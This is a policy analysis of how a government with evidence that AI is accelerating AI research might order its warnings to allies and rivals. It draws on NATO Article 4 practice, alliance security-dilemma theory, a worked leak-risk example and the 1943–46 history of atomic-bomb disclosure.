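# Whether to Brief Allies Before Rival States About AI Acceleration

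## The choice a government faces when AI speeds up AI research

A government with good evidence that AI systems are speeding up AI research has to decide which other governments to tell, and in what order. It can start with the few allies it already trusts with secrets, brief a whole alliance at once, or tell allies and rivals together. Allies that hear late may resent it and cooperate less. A rival that discovers allied talks before anyone has explained them may think the allies are preparing to act against it.

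No government has publicly given such a warning. The limited evidence on whether to tell allies before rivals comes from related cases, in which governments had to choose whom to tell first about nuclear weapons, military crises, new alliances, accidents and, in 2026, dangerous AI capabilities.

### AI acceleration and the evidence for it

AI acceleration means AI systems speeding up the research that produces better AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop. AI systems take over research tasks, which has much the same effect as hiring more researchers, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems that can take over more tasks. Software matters most in the near term because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips take years to manufacture. Part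 of the loop is already in place. The paper cites figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development with people overseeing it only in broad terms, and by August that share had reached 26%.

It is less clear whether the loop reinforces itself. Good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, data can run short, some tasks resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more. Researchers express the first of these problems as a number, r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and slows if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If those values held after full automation, and nothing else slowed research, the pace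 would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks, which is not long for a round of diplomacy. Those are big assumptions, and the data behind r are thin.

The most detailed outside measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal records of test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks,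 they estimated the new rate at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That figure depends a good deal on the method. Other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

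Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in what researchers can do. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress in capabilities comes from better software and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for total progress to double. Software progress in turn needs both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labor. After allowing for the easy ideas running out, Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold increase and calls this very uncertain. The estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.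 METR's estimate also led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, to revise their forecast. They now expect that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027.

Anthropic considers acceleration serious when one year brings the progress that two years would have brought at the old pace, automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain, and more acceleration looks likely to follow. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's assessment changed from one stock-market filing to the next. On November 2, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it wrote that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

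A government that waits for proof of acceleration instead of acting on an expectation of it will probably warn late. Test scores establish a faster trend only after the research behind them is over, and Anthropic concedes that in the past it recognized a significant acceleration only afterward. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the line. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations lean toward thinking they had not. So in November, people with inside data still disagreed about whether the models had crossed the line by July.

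By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, lists among its headline findings that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. Yet at the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true, since AI may help a great deal with parts of research without much changing the overall pace. A remark in an interview is also weaker evidence than a formal assessment. But a government deciding whether to warn anybody would still have one leading company reporting a doubling and another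 reporting no significant change.

A government facing this choice would also know things that other governments do not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's released models can still argue that the pace, apart from one jump, has stayed the same, but that this argument fails once the unreleased models are included. Much of the data that would settle the matter exists only inside the companies, as Chan and colleagues stress, and current reporting rules do not reliably lead to its disclosure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, so if any government gets a clear view first, it is likely to be the US government.

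A government that briefs its allies also has to decide what evidence it can share. The evidence most likely to convince them is also what a rival's laboratories would most like to have, so leaving out detail makes a briefing safer but less persuasive. Anthropic faced the same difficulty when it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

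The acceleration itself, by contrast, is hardly a secret, and Beijing can learn of it from public reporting. The Chinese technology site DoNews covered Anthropic's November 2 filing the next day in 杨's *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (2026), whose headline says that Anthropic may soon reach the threshold of AI markedly accelerating its research. A rival cannot learn from a stock-market filing how seriously the American government takes the acceleration, on what evidence, or what it means to do about it.

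### The possible orders

The warning state is the government that holds the evidence and decides to share it. Its close allies are the few governments with which it already shares secret intelligence. For the United States, these are mainly Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. The wider coalition includes all treaty allies and partners, such as the 32 members of NATO or the states of the European Union. A rival state is a competing power outside the alliance that might respond to the warning by racing, sabotage or mobilization. For the United States, the obvious candidate is China.

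In an allies-first order, the warning state briefs its allies before it tells the rival. It can start with its close allies or with a wider coalition. Close allies have secure channels and officials who are used to handling one another's secrets, but if the United States briefed only them, it would leave out France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Starting with the wider coalition avoids insulting those governments, but many more people would then know the secret.

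Simultaneous notification means giving allies and rivals the same notice at the same time. It gives rivals little reason to suspect that the allies have been plotting, though some allies may question the value of an alliance that doesn't give them even a day's head start. The warning state could also tell the rival first. This makes some sense if the rival is the only other government able to do much about the danger, for instance by agreeing to a mutual slowdown. It is also a useful comparison because it gives allies the most reason to complain.

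Briefing a rival early requires a working channel to it, and the channel between Washington and Beijing on AI has been limited. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, looks back on the attempt to build one in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). American and Chinese officials held their first session on AI risk in Geneva in 2024, but it produced no significant results. That November, the two presidents jointly affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone would dispute that statement, yet it took more than a year to negotiate. A warning is easier in one respect, since it needs no agreed text, but the harder part is getting China to believe it. Sullivan describes the Chinese government as inherently skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk. If the country that leads in AI warned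 that AI research had become dangerously fast, Chinese officials might suspect that the warning was meant to slow China down.

Besides choosing whom to brief first, the warning state must choose whether to inform other governments or consult them. Informing means telling a government about a decision already made, whereas consulting means asking for its view while the decision can still change. For example, a state might be considering restricting exports of advanced chips or ordering a company to halt a training run. If it calls an ally the evening before the announcement, it is informing that ally. If it calls two weeks earlier and would drop or change the plan in response to a good objection, it is consulting. Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty requires NATO members to consult when one of them considers its security threatened.

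Officials can blur the difference between consulting an ally and informing it, and have reason to, because consultation flatters the ally and informing is quicker. An ally can receive news in an hour, but a considered answer takes longer and spreads the news to more people, because the ally has to bring in ministers, lawyers, intelligence analysts and probably some engineers. An ally can therefore be told first and still have no say, and it may mind that more than it would have minded being told later.

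### What allies fear

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, a 1984 paper by the political scientist Glenn Snyder, offers an explanation for why an ally would care so much about a few days. Snyder argues that a state fears both abandonment, in which its ally is not there when it matters, and entrapment, in which its ally drags it into a conflict it wants no part of. Easing one fear tends to worsen the other. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) restate the problem from the side of the state managing an ally. Supporting the ally calms its doubts but may encourage it to take risks, while restraining it lowers the risk of a fight but may convince it that the alliance is not worth much.

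An ally that finds out it was told late about AI acceleration, or not told at all, has reason to think the warning state will settle the matter alone or with the rival. It may also wonder what else it has not been told. The warning state can lose the ally's trust or cooperation as a result. The ally may decline to join export controls, withhold its own intelligence, or start building AI capacity that depends less on the warning state.

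The order of briefings can offend close allies as well as the governments told last. If Washington tells four close allies on Monday and NATO on Friday, the other members can learn on Friday that they rank below those four. A warning state could avoid this by telling everyone on Friday, but its closest partners, who expect earlier notice, would then feel slighted. Any order will disappoint some partners, and the damage depends on what each thought it was owed.

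An early briefing can expose an ally to entrapment, which means being drawn into another country's dispute. A government that knows about the problem in advance will come under pressure to act, perhaps by restricting trade with a country that buys many of its exports. The rival may later treat it as an accomplice. Some allies might therefore prefer a call on the day, even though governments complain about being left out. This is a reason to ask allies what they want to hear, and how early, before there is anything to tell them.

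### How a rival reads allied talks

The political scientist Robert Jervis studied the same kind of problem between adversaries, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) calls the security dilemma. Much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. A navy that keeps a country's shipping lanes open can also raid another country's coast. Even if neither side wants war, each sees what the other could do and prepares for it, and each takes the other's preparations as a threat.

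The dilemma is most severe for statesmen who do not know they are in it. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson insisted that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and answered any country that felt threatened with the proverb "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. By this reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty would itself have been evidence of Soviet aggression. Acheson may have been entirely right about American intentions, but the reasoning leaves an innocent, frightened rival no way to show that it is innocent.

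Allied briefings on AI acceleration could go wrong in this way. The allies see them as precautions, but a rival sees senior officials making unscheduled visits, new secrecy around data centers, and perhaps a fresh round of chip controls, all without explanation. It may conclude that the allies are mobilizing as a bloc to act against it. Jervis argues that the security dilemma becomes insoluble when each state fears that many others are likely to join in any attack. By that logic, thirty-one briefed allies are more alarming than four. Secrecy may make the smaller group more alarming, however, since a small closed circle can look more like a conspiracy than a large open meeting does. Jervis's argument gives little guidance on this.

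AI acceleration also removes a usual check on the dilemma. Jervis observes that a state able to survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before it reacts. In the debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash program thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. Chan and colleagues describe AI in a way that is much closer to the supporters' view. They argue that a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could push its rivals to take or threaten preemptive action. A rival government that believes this will not wait to learn what the allied meetings were about before it reacts.

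Telling a rival early may still be a mistake. Jervis warns just as clearly against taking an aggressive state for a frightened one. British leaders between the wars, anxious not to repeat 1914, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Early notice will reassure a rival that is only frightened, but a rival set on winning will use the extra days to steal models or speed up its own program. The wiser order depends partly on which kind of rival the warning state faces, and the warning state will seldom be sure.

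Snyder's point that the two dilemmas interact complicates the choice. Calling the rival early is conciliatory, and conciliating an adversary makes allies fear abandonment. A long private consultation with allies reassures them but gives the rival more time to discover it and draw its own conclusions. Reducing the harm of excluding allies therefore tends to raise the risk that the rival sees bloc mobilization. How fast that risk rises depends on how well the allies keep the consultation secret.

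### A worked example of leaks

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that every briefed government has a 0.5% chance of leaking on any given day, independently of the others and of what happened the day before. Each then keeps the secret for one day with probability 0.995. All of them keep it for the whole period with probability 0.995 multiplied by itself once for every government and every day. The chance that the rival hears from someone else first is whatever remains:

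1 − 0.995^(governments × days)

| Allies briefed | Rival told after one day | Rival told after one week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 close allies | 2% | 13% |
| 31 NATO allies | 14% | 66% |

On these assumptions, the risk that the rival hears first depends only on the number of governments told multiplied by the number of days they know before the rival is told. Telling 31 allies a day ahead of the rival makes 31 government-days, and telling four allies a week ahead makes 28, so the two carry almost the same risk. A warning state can therefore inform all its NATO allies at a tolerable risk if it tells the rival soon afterward. Consulting them all is much riskier because consultation takes days, and each day with 31 governments carries 31 times the risk of a day with one. A mixed plan falls between the two. If the warning state consults four allies for a week, then informs the other 27 and waits one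 more day before telling the rival, it accumulates 59 government-days and a 26% chance that the rival hears first.

The assumption that governments leak independently is a major simplification. Allies often receive the same document over the same network, and one well-placed spy can read it wherever it goes. In the extreme case that all the briefed governments leak together or not at all, the chance of a leak over a week is about 3% whether four are briefed or 31. To the extent that leaks share a cause, keeping the circle small reduces the risk less than the table suggests, but speed still helps.

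Giving every government the same rate is also unrealistic. One careless government with a 5% daily chance adds about as much risk as ten with 0.5%, so which allies are briefed can matter more than how many. The rate also won't stay constant, because more people in each government are told as the consultation goes on, so the risk is probably higher on day seven than on day one.

Some leaks are deliberate. An ally that fears entrapment may tell a newspaper about the plan to stop it. An official whose government was told late and only in part has less reason than most to protect the secret. The chance of such a leak depends on how the warning state has treated its partners, so a fixed daily percentage cannot capture it.

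## NATO Article 4 and the duty to consult allies

Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty commits members to consult one another about threats. The United States could use this commitment to brief the wider coalition on evidence of AI acceleration, and an ally that suspected Washington of withholding information could invoke it to demand a meeting.

### How Article 4 works

Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty requires members to "consult together" whenever any one of them believes that the territorial integrity, political independence or security of any member is under threat. A single government can call for talks without a vote. The threat does not have to be an armed attack or affect the government that asks for the talks.

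Once a member invokes the article, the matter goes to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, on which every member sits. The treaty sets no deadline, but NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* (2025) explains that the Council can meet quickly because every member keeps a permanent delegation at headquarters in Brussels.

The Council does not have to decide anything. It acts only by consensus, so one reluctant member can prevent a joint response, and some talks end with only a statement. The talks also do not automatically lead to Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Bob Deen, an analyst at the Clingendael think tank, notes in the Associated Press' *NATO allies held Article 4 consultations after Russian drone incursion* (2025) that members can use either article without the other. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, they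 invoked Article 5 without first invoking Article 4.

Even after the September 11 attacks in 2001, the allies waited for evidence before fully invoking Article 5. According to the Belfer Center's *NATO's Article 5 Explained*, they agreed on September 12 that it would apply if the attack had come from abroad, but confirmed it only on October 2, after a briefing on the investigation. Nobody doubted that the attack had happened. A state warning its allies about AI would be asking them to believe in a danger inside a few companies' data centers, on evidence it might be reluctant to show them.

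### Whether an AI warning would qualify

Article 4 is worded broadly enough to cover a warning about AI. The treaty does not define "security", and Turkey's 2015 request concerned terrorist attacks, so the threat does not have to come from another state. The United States could argue that a rival might steal its models, or that nobody could reliably control what the accelerated research produced. Other members could not stop the meeting even if they doubted the argument.

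An AI warning would be an unusual use of Article 4 because governments have so far invoked it over threats from outside the alliance, whereas the acceleration would be taking place in American companies. Nothing in the text prevents France, for example, from calling for talks about a danger that originates in California, and Anthropic's stock-market filings would give France sufficient grounds to do so.

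The duty to consult is weaker than it looks because it depends on a government's opinion of its own situation. A government still studying the evidence has not yet formed the opinion that triggers the duty. With Anthropic reporting serious acceleration and Google reporting none, US officials could honestly say for months that they were still studying the evidence. An ally could force a meeting in the meantime but could not make the United States share its evidence there.

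### What counts as consultation

NATO uses "consultation" to mean exchanging information, notifying allies of decisions that governments have taken or are about to take, or holding discussions aimed at a common policy. A warning state could therefore consult its allies in this sense simply by telling them what it had decided. Turkey did something like this in 2015, when it requested consultations partly to tell the allies what measures it was taking.

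NATO members have argued since the 1950s about how much more consultation they owe each other. In April 1954 the Council adopted a Canadian resolution urging governments to give the Council information on political developments that concerned other members. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, accepted it on the understanding that consultation would stay "within the bounds of common sense". He argued that a country with worldwide interests could not ask its allies about everything, and that in a sudden emergency acting was more important than talking.

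In 1956, after Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal, Britain and France secretly agreed with Israel on a plan to retake it by force. They hid the plan from the United States, which they had good reason to think would object. Once the operation began, the United States put financial pressure on Britain to help end it. Suez shows the risk of relying on a general duty to consult, because a government has the most reason to evade that duty when it expects its allies to object.

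That December, the Committee of Three, made up of the foreign ministers of Canada, Italy and Norway, published the best-known statement of what consultation should mean. NATO had appointed them in May, before the Suez crisis began, but the crisis made the other members much readier to listen. The committee wrote that consultation meant more than telling the Council about national decisions already taken. Governments should discuss problems "in the early stages of policy formation, and before national positions become fixed". The committee excused a government only when prior consultation was obviously impossible.

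Lack of time would rarely excuse a government from consulting its allies before it warned rival states about AI acceleration. The evidence builds up over weeks or months, as it did during METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, so a government could consult its allies while it was still deciding. A sudden discovery, such as the theft of a powerful model, could leave too little time for that.

### The Athens Guidelines and the alert of 1973

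At Athens in May 1962, the NATO allies agreed on guidelines under which the United States and Britain would consult the Council before using nuclear weapons, if time and circumstances permitted. After an unmistakable Soviet nuclear strike, there would be almost no time to consult. A full-scale conventional attack would probably leave some time, and in any lesser conflict the allies were to consult before any decision to use nuclear weapons.

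A similar scale could work for AI. The warning state might promise its allies two weeks of consultation on a gradual acceleration and a telephone call on the day of a theft. Allies would then know what to expect and have less reason to take a short deadline as an insult.

In October 1973 the United States raised the readiness of its forces, including its nuclear forces, without consulting anybody. Israel was at war with Egypt and Syria. On the evening of October 24, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Nixon that the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone to enforce a ceasefire. The main steps that followed, in Washington time, were these:

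| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 11:41 p.m., October 24 | American commanders receive the order to raise their alert level |
| About 1 a.m., October 25 | Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, tells the British ambassador |
| Later that morning in Brussels | The American ambassador tells the North Atlantic Council, as news of the alert spreads |
| About 5:40 a.m. | Nixon's reply reaches the Soviet embassy, with no mention of the alert |

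Washington did not tell Moscow about the alert. Moscow learned of it that morning from its own monitoring and from news reports. Because of its special position, Britain heard hours before most of the alliance, but this was more than an hour after the order had gone out, and Britain had no influence over the decision.

The Athens promise covered the use of nuclear weapons, not the readiness of the forces that carried them, so the alert did not strictly break it. European governments were still angry. The alert included American forces on their territory, so a Soviet reply might have hit them. Snyder later described this fear as entrapment. European governments were also quarrelling with Washington over American arms shipments to Israel from European ports and bases, and it is hard to say how much of the damage came from that quarrel and how much from the late notice. In June 1974 the Council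 adopted a declaration in Ottawa that promised "frank and timely consultations", which suggests that the complaint about notice was more than an excuse.

Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Kremlin's discussions, later recalled that some leaders wanted to answer the alert with a mobilization of their own. Brezhnev chose not to respond. The outcome was good, but it depended on one man's judgment, and nobody in Washington had tried to reassure him.

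### The nine invocations

No member formally invoked Article 4 during the Cold War. The first request came in 2003, and NATO lists nine up to September 2025. The table below shows them with their outcomes, which come mostly from the Belfer Center.

| Date | Member | Occasion | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 10, 2003 | Turkey | Likely war in neighboring Iraq | A package of defensive measures |
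| June 22, 2012 | Turkey | Syria shot down a Turkish jet | Condemnation |
| October 3, 2012 | Turkey | Syrian shells killed five civilians | Patriot air-defense missiles, after a further request in November |
| March 3, 2014 | Poland | Russian action against Ukraine | Deployments in the Black Sea, more aid to Ukraine |
| July 26, 2015 | Turkey | Terrorist attacks | Condemnation |
| February 28, 2020 | Turkey | Air strikes in Syria killed Turkish soldiers | Condemnation, stronger air defenses for Turkey |
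| February 24, 2022 | Eight eastern members | Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine | Stronger defenses in the east |
| September 10, 2025 | Poland | Russian drones in Polish airspace | A new air-defense mission |
| September 23, 2025 (date of talks) | Estonia | Russian fighters in Estonian airspace | A Council statement |

Almost all Article 4 requests followed events that were already public. Eight members asked for talks in February 2022 on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, although the United States had been warning its allies about the invasion for months through other channels.

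Turkey's 2003 request is the exception, and the closest parallel to an AI warning, because it concerned a war that had not yet begun. It was also the most divisive. France, Germany and Belgium had been blocking plans for Turkey's defense because they thought planning would treat the war as inevitable while diplomacy continued. Six days after the request, the allies got around the deadlock by moving the decision to a committee on which France did not sit. An AI warning could divide them in the same way, because some members would want to prepare at once and others would worry that preparations would help bring on the contest they all wanted to avoid.

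### Poland and Estonia in 2025

On the night of September 9–10, 2025, Poland detected 21 drones in its airspace, most of them arriving from Belarus. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three (Liang, 2025, *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*). Because the ambassadors of NATO's 32 members already had a regular Council meeting that day, they were able to hold the Article 4 talks there within hours.

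Two days later Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, and the alliance's top commander announced Eastern Sentry, a mission to strengthen air defenses along the eastern flank. Rutte called the incursion "reckless" and "unacceptable" whether or not Russia had intended it. The United Nations Security Council, including Russia, discussed the drones the same day at Poland's request. Poland had in effect consulted its allies two days before discussing the incursion with Russia.

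Russian officials denied aiming at Poland and implied that their drones could not fly that far. Media outlets and Polish authorities examined the wreckage and identified it as Russian. The chief of Belarus's general staff blamed electronic jamming by Russia and Ukraine for sending drones off course, and claimed that Belarusian forces had exchanged information with their Polish and Lithuanian counterparts. If that is true, a military channel between NATO members and a Russian ally was working during the incident.

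Estonia's case came nine days after Poland's. On September 19, three armed Russian MiG-31 fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace before Italian, Finnish and Swedish aircraft escorted them out. The Council met four days later and issued a formal statement that condemned Russia's actions as escalatory and warned that they risked miscalculation. Russia's defense ministry denied any violation and said the aircraft had stayed over neutral waters.

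Estonia's talks produced less than Poland's. The Eastern Sentry mission was already eleven days old when the Council met on Estonia, although the Belfer Center credits both sets of talks with leading to it. Estonia did get a strong public statement and its allies' attention, which may have been most of what it wanted.

Both governments could show their allies radar tracks, and Poland could also show debris found in a field. A government that warned its allies about AI acceleration would have to disclose company records to offer comparable evidence.

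### Council meetings without Article 4 in 2026

No member had invoked Article 4 in 2026 by late November, despite several occasions to do so. The latest requests were Poland's and Estonia's in autumn 2025, according to *В НАТО призвали страны реже запрашивать консультации по статье 4* (Ананьева, 2026), a Russian state media report on calls to use the article less often.

On July 30 a Russian cruise missile came down in Poland, and further airspace violations followed there and in Romania. NATO (2026) reported that the Council met on August 12 to discuss them and expressed full solidarity with the members concerned. The report did not mention Article 4. *NATO Calls the Poland and Romania Airspace Violations Evidence of Russia's Increasing* (2026), from the defense newsletter Großwald, compares this report with the Estonian statement. The Council now described Russia as increasingly tolerant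 of risk, which is harsher than a warning about miscalculation. But it did so in a news item instead of a formal statement, did not demand that Russia stop, and announced no new forces.

A graver incident followed on November 20. PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026) initially reported two missiles and a suspected drone, but later reports count three missiles. They landed about 35 kilometers from European troops who were rehearsing a possible postwar mission to Ukraine. Kommersant's *Rapporteur* (2026), citing the news site of that name, reports that the Polish government planned to invoke Article 4, then settled for an emergency meeting. The meeting was set for November 23. ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026) reports that on December 1 Rutte acknowledged the allies had "no consensus"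 on shooting down missiles before they reached Poland. By then NATO had sent a surveillance plane and was considering more equipment.

Rutte's office had reportedly advised members to use Article 4 sparingly, for fear that frequent use would make it meaningless. A government that invoked it over AI would be treating test scores as more serious than missiles on Polish soil. That would get attention, but it might also look absurd to the Polish government. An ordinary Council meeting at short notice would bring the same governments together, and would probably work just as well for a state that wanted to warn its allies.

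### Whether formal talks alarm a rival more

One argument for quiet talks is that invoking a treaty article sends a rival a stronger signal. A Swiss reporter raised this with Rutte after the Estonian talks, asking whether Moscow would see two invocations within days as nervousness. According to NATO's transcript, Rutte defended both requests by citing the number of drones over Poland and the location and duration of the flight over Estonia, but he did not say how Russia would interpret the requests.

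Russia's public behavior gives the argument little support. Russian officials denied responsibility after the formal talks of September 2025 and again in November 2026, when Poland had chosen not to invoke Article 4. Incursions continued whether or not allies met under the article. Rutte's office reportedly gave its advice to preserve the article's value, not to avoid provoking Moscow.

This is a weak test, though. Public denials reveal little about private alarm, and Russia knew what the allies were meeting to discuss, which China would not if the Council suddenly met about AI. Military activity also seems more likely to frighten a rival than what a meeting is called. The Soviet leaders who proposed mobilizing in 1973 were reacting to an American alert, and a NATO nuclear exercise in 1983 may have worried Moscow more than any Council session.

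The practical difference between invoking Article 4 and calling an ordinary meeting is publicity. Article 4 does not require a government to announce its request, but members have made theirs public, and a secret request to 31 other governments might not stay secret for long. A rival would then learn almost at once that the allies thought the matter urgent, but not what they meant to do. A warning state that invoked Article 4 would therefore do well to call Beijing the same day. An ordinary meeting might give it a little longer, but China could find out about the talks itself and wonder why nobody had mentioned them.

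### Governments outside Article 4

Article 4 does not cover every government that an American warning about AI would need to reach. Australia and New Zealand belong to the Five Eyes but not to NATO. Japan and South Korea, which are very important to the supply of advanced chips, are also outside NATO. The United States has separate treaties with these countries, and their terms differ. The treaty with Japan provides for consultation at either side's request when Japan's security or peace in the Far East is threatened. The treaty with South Korea ties consultation to the threat of an external armed attack. AI acceleration is not such an attack, so the treaty would not require Washington to brief Seoul, though Washington could choose to.

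The European Union may create its own consultation procedure. Its defense ministers have discussed an emergency mechanism for hybrid attacks such as sabotage, according to The Insider's *EU weighs NATO Article 4-style mechanism to coordinate response to hybrid attacks* (2026). It could include Ireland, Austria, Malta and Cyprus, which are in the EU but not in NATO, but a mechanism designed for hybrid attacks might not suit an AI warning.

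Article 4 doesn't require a member to brief a rival, or forbid it from doing so before, during or after the allied talks. NATO has no standing council with China. Poland's use of the UN Security Council in 2025 is one possible model, since China has a permanent seat there, but a public session is a poor place for a first warning. A government that wanted Beijing to hear the news calmly would have to deliver it directly.

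## The atomic bomb and the order in which Britain and the Soviet Union were told, 1943–46

The atomic bomb is the closest historical match for a warning about AI acceleration. During the Second World War the United States held a secret technical lead, shared it with Britain and Canada, and hid it from the Soviet Union, a partner against Germany and a likely rival afterward. President Truman first mentioned the weapon to Stalin thirteen days before the bombing of Hiroshima. The match is imperfect because American leaders were deciding whether to disclose a weapon they meant to use, not whether to warn others of a danger.

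### The Quebec Agreement

British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, but the American project soon overtook theirs, and by early 1943 the Americans were telling them much less. Roosevelt and Churchill repaired the partnership at Quebec on August 19, 1943. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they promised not to use the bomb against each other, not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent, and not to give third parties any information about it "except by mutual consent". A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Its members would share everything, but exchanges about the design of large plants would need special arrangements.

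Under these terms, the United States could not tell the Soviet Union about the bomb without Britain's agreement, and Britain needed American agreement to do the same. This bound Britain even though, as Hymans (2009) points out in *Britain and Hiroshima*, its own alliance with the Soviet Union included a generous agreement on sharing technology. The United States had given its closest ally a veto rather than just a right to be consulted, so it could no longer decide alone when to tell its rival. A government seeking allied help with AI could make the same bargain without giving much thought to the rival.

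In practice, Churchill alone held the veto. He refused to brief his full cabinet or his military chiefs, and wrote "What can they do about it?" beside one adviser's plea that he brief them. Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister in July 1945, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

The American request for Britain's consent to use the atomic bomb on Japan reached London on April 30, 1945. Churchill took three weeks to reply and almost another month to approve the formal instructions. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records Britain's agreement on July 4. In those nine weeks, the British government never debated whether to consent. Hymans shows that Churchill's three main advisers on the bomb all had doubts about using it without more diplomatic preparation. Washington had asked in good time, but hardly anyone on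 the British side knew enough to give a considered answer.

### Bohr's case for telling Moscow early

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and joined the Anglo-American project. He came to believe that the Soviet Union should hear about the bomb before it was ready, so that the allies could discuss how to control it while they were still fighting on the same side. He did not propose handing over designs.

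Bohr argued that other industrial countries could eventually build bombs of their own, because physicists everywhere already understood the basic science and production would get easier. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) made public his memorandum of July 1944, in which he warned that any temporary advantage might "be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". Preventing a secret arms race would require countries to open their laboratories and factories to one another. They would do that only if they trusted one another, and Bohr thought early consultation could help create that trust.

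Hymans found that senior British officials had encouraged and coached Bohr, whom historians often portray as a lone idealist. One was Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, who had apparently raised the problem with Bohr first. In March 1944 Anderson told Churchill that the choice was between international control and an arms race with the Soviet Union. He cautiously suggested inviting the Russians to help design a system of control. Churchill refused then and again in April.

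Anderson's circle then arranged for Bohr to see Churchill on May 16. Churchill kept interrupting Bohr to discuss other matters with his science adviser, Lord Cherwell. "He scolded us like two schoolboys," Bohr recalled. When Bohr asked if he could write instead, Churchill said he would be honored to receive a letter, but not one about politics. The resulting letter (Bohr, 1944, *Bohr Letter to Churchill*) refers to "an eventual competition about the formidable weapon" and never mentions the Soviet Union.

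Roosevelt received Bohr more politely on August 26, and Bohr came away hopeful. Three weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. In their memorandum, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" with a view to an agreement on control, and decided that the matter should stay utterly secret. "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project. They also ordered inquiries to make sure that Bohr was not leaking information, "particularly to the Russians". No evidence against him emerged in the next few days. The *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), by the American science administrator Vannevar Bush, records that Bush and the project's military chief saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet.

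Bush had learned of Roosevelt's thinking at a White House meeting on September 22. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) suggests that Bohr's proposal had reached him badly distorted. Bush believed that Bohr wanted to use the bomb as a threat against Germany and to keep the postwar peace through Anglo-American control, which was nearly the opposite of what Bohr intended. Bush himself feared that working too closely with Britain, without considering the rest of the world, might badly damage relations with Russia. He did not tell the president this because Cherwell, a British adviser, was in the room.

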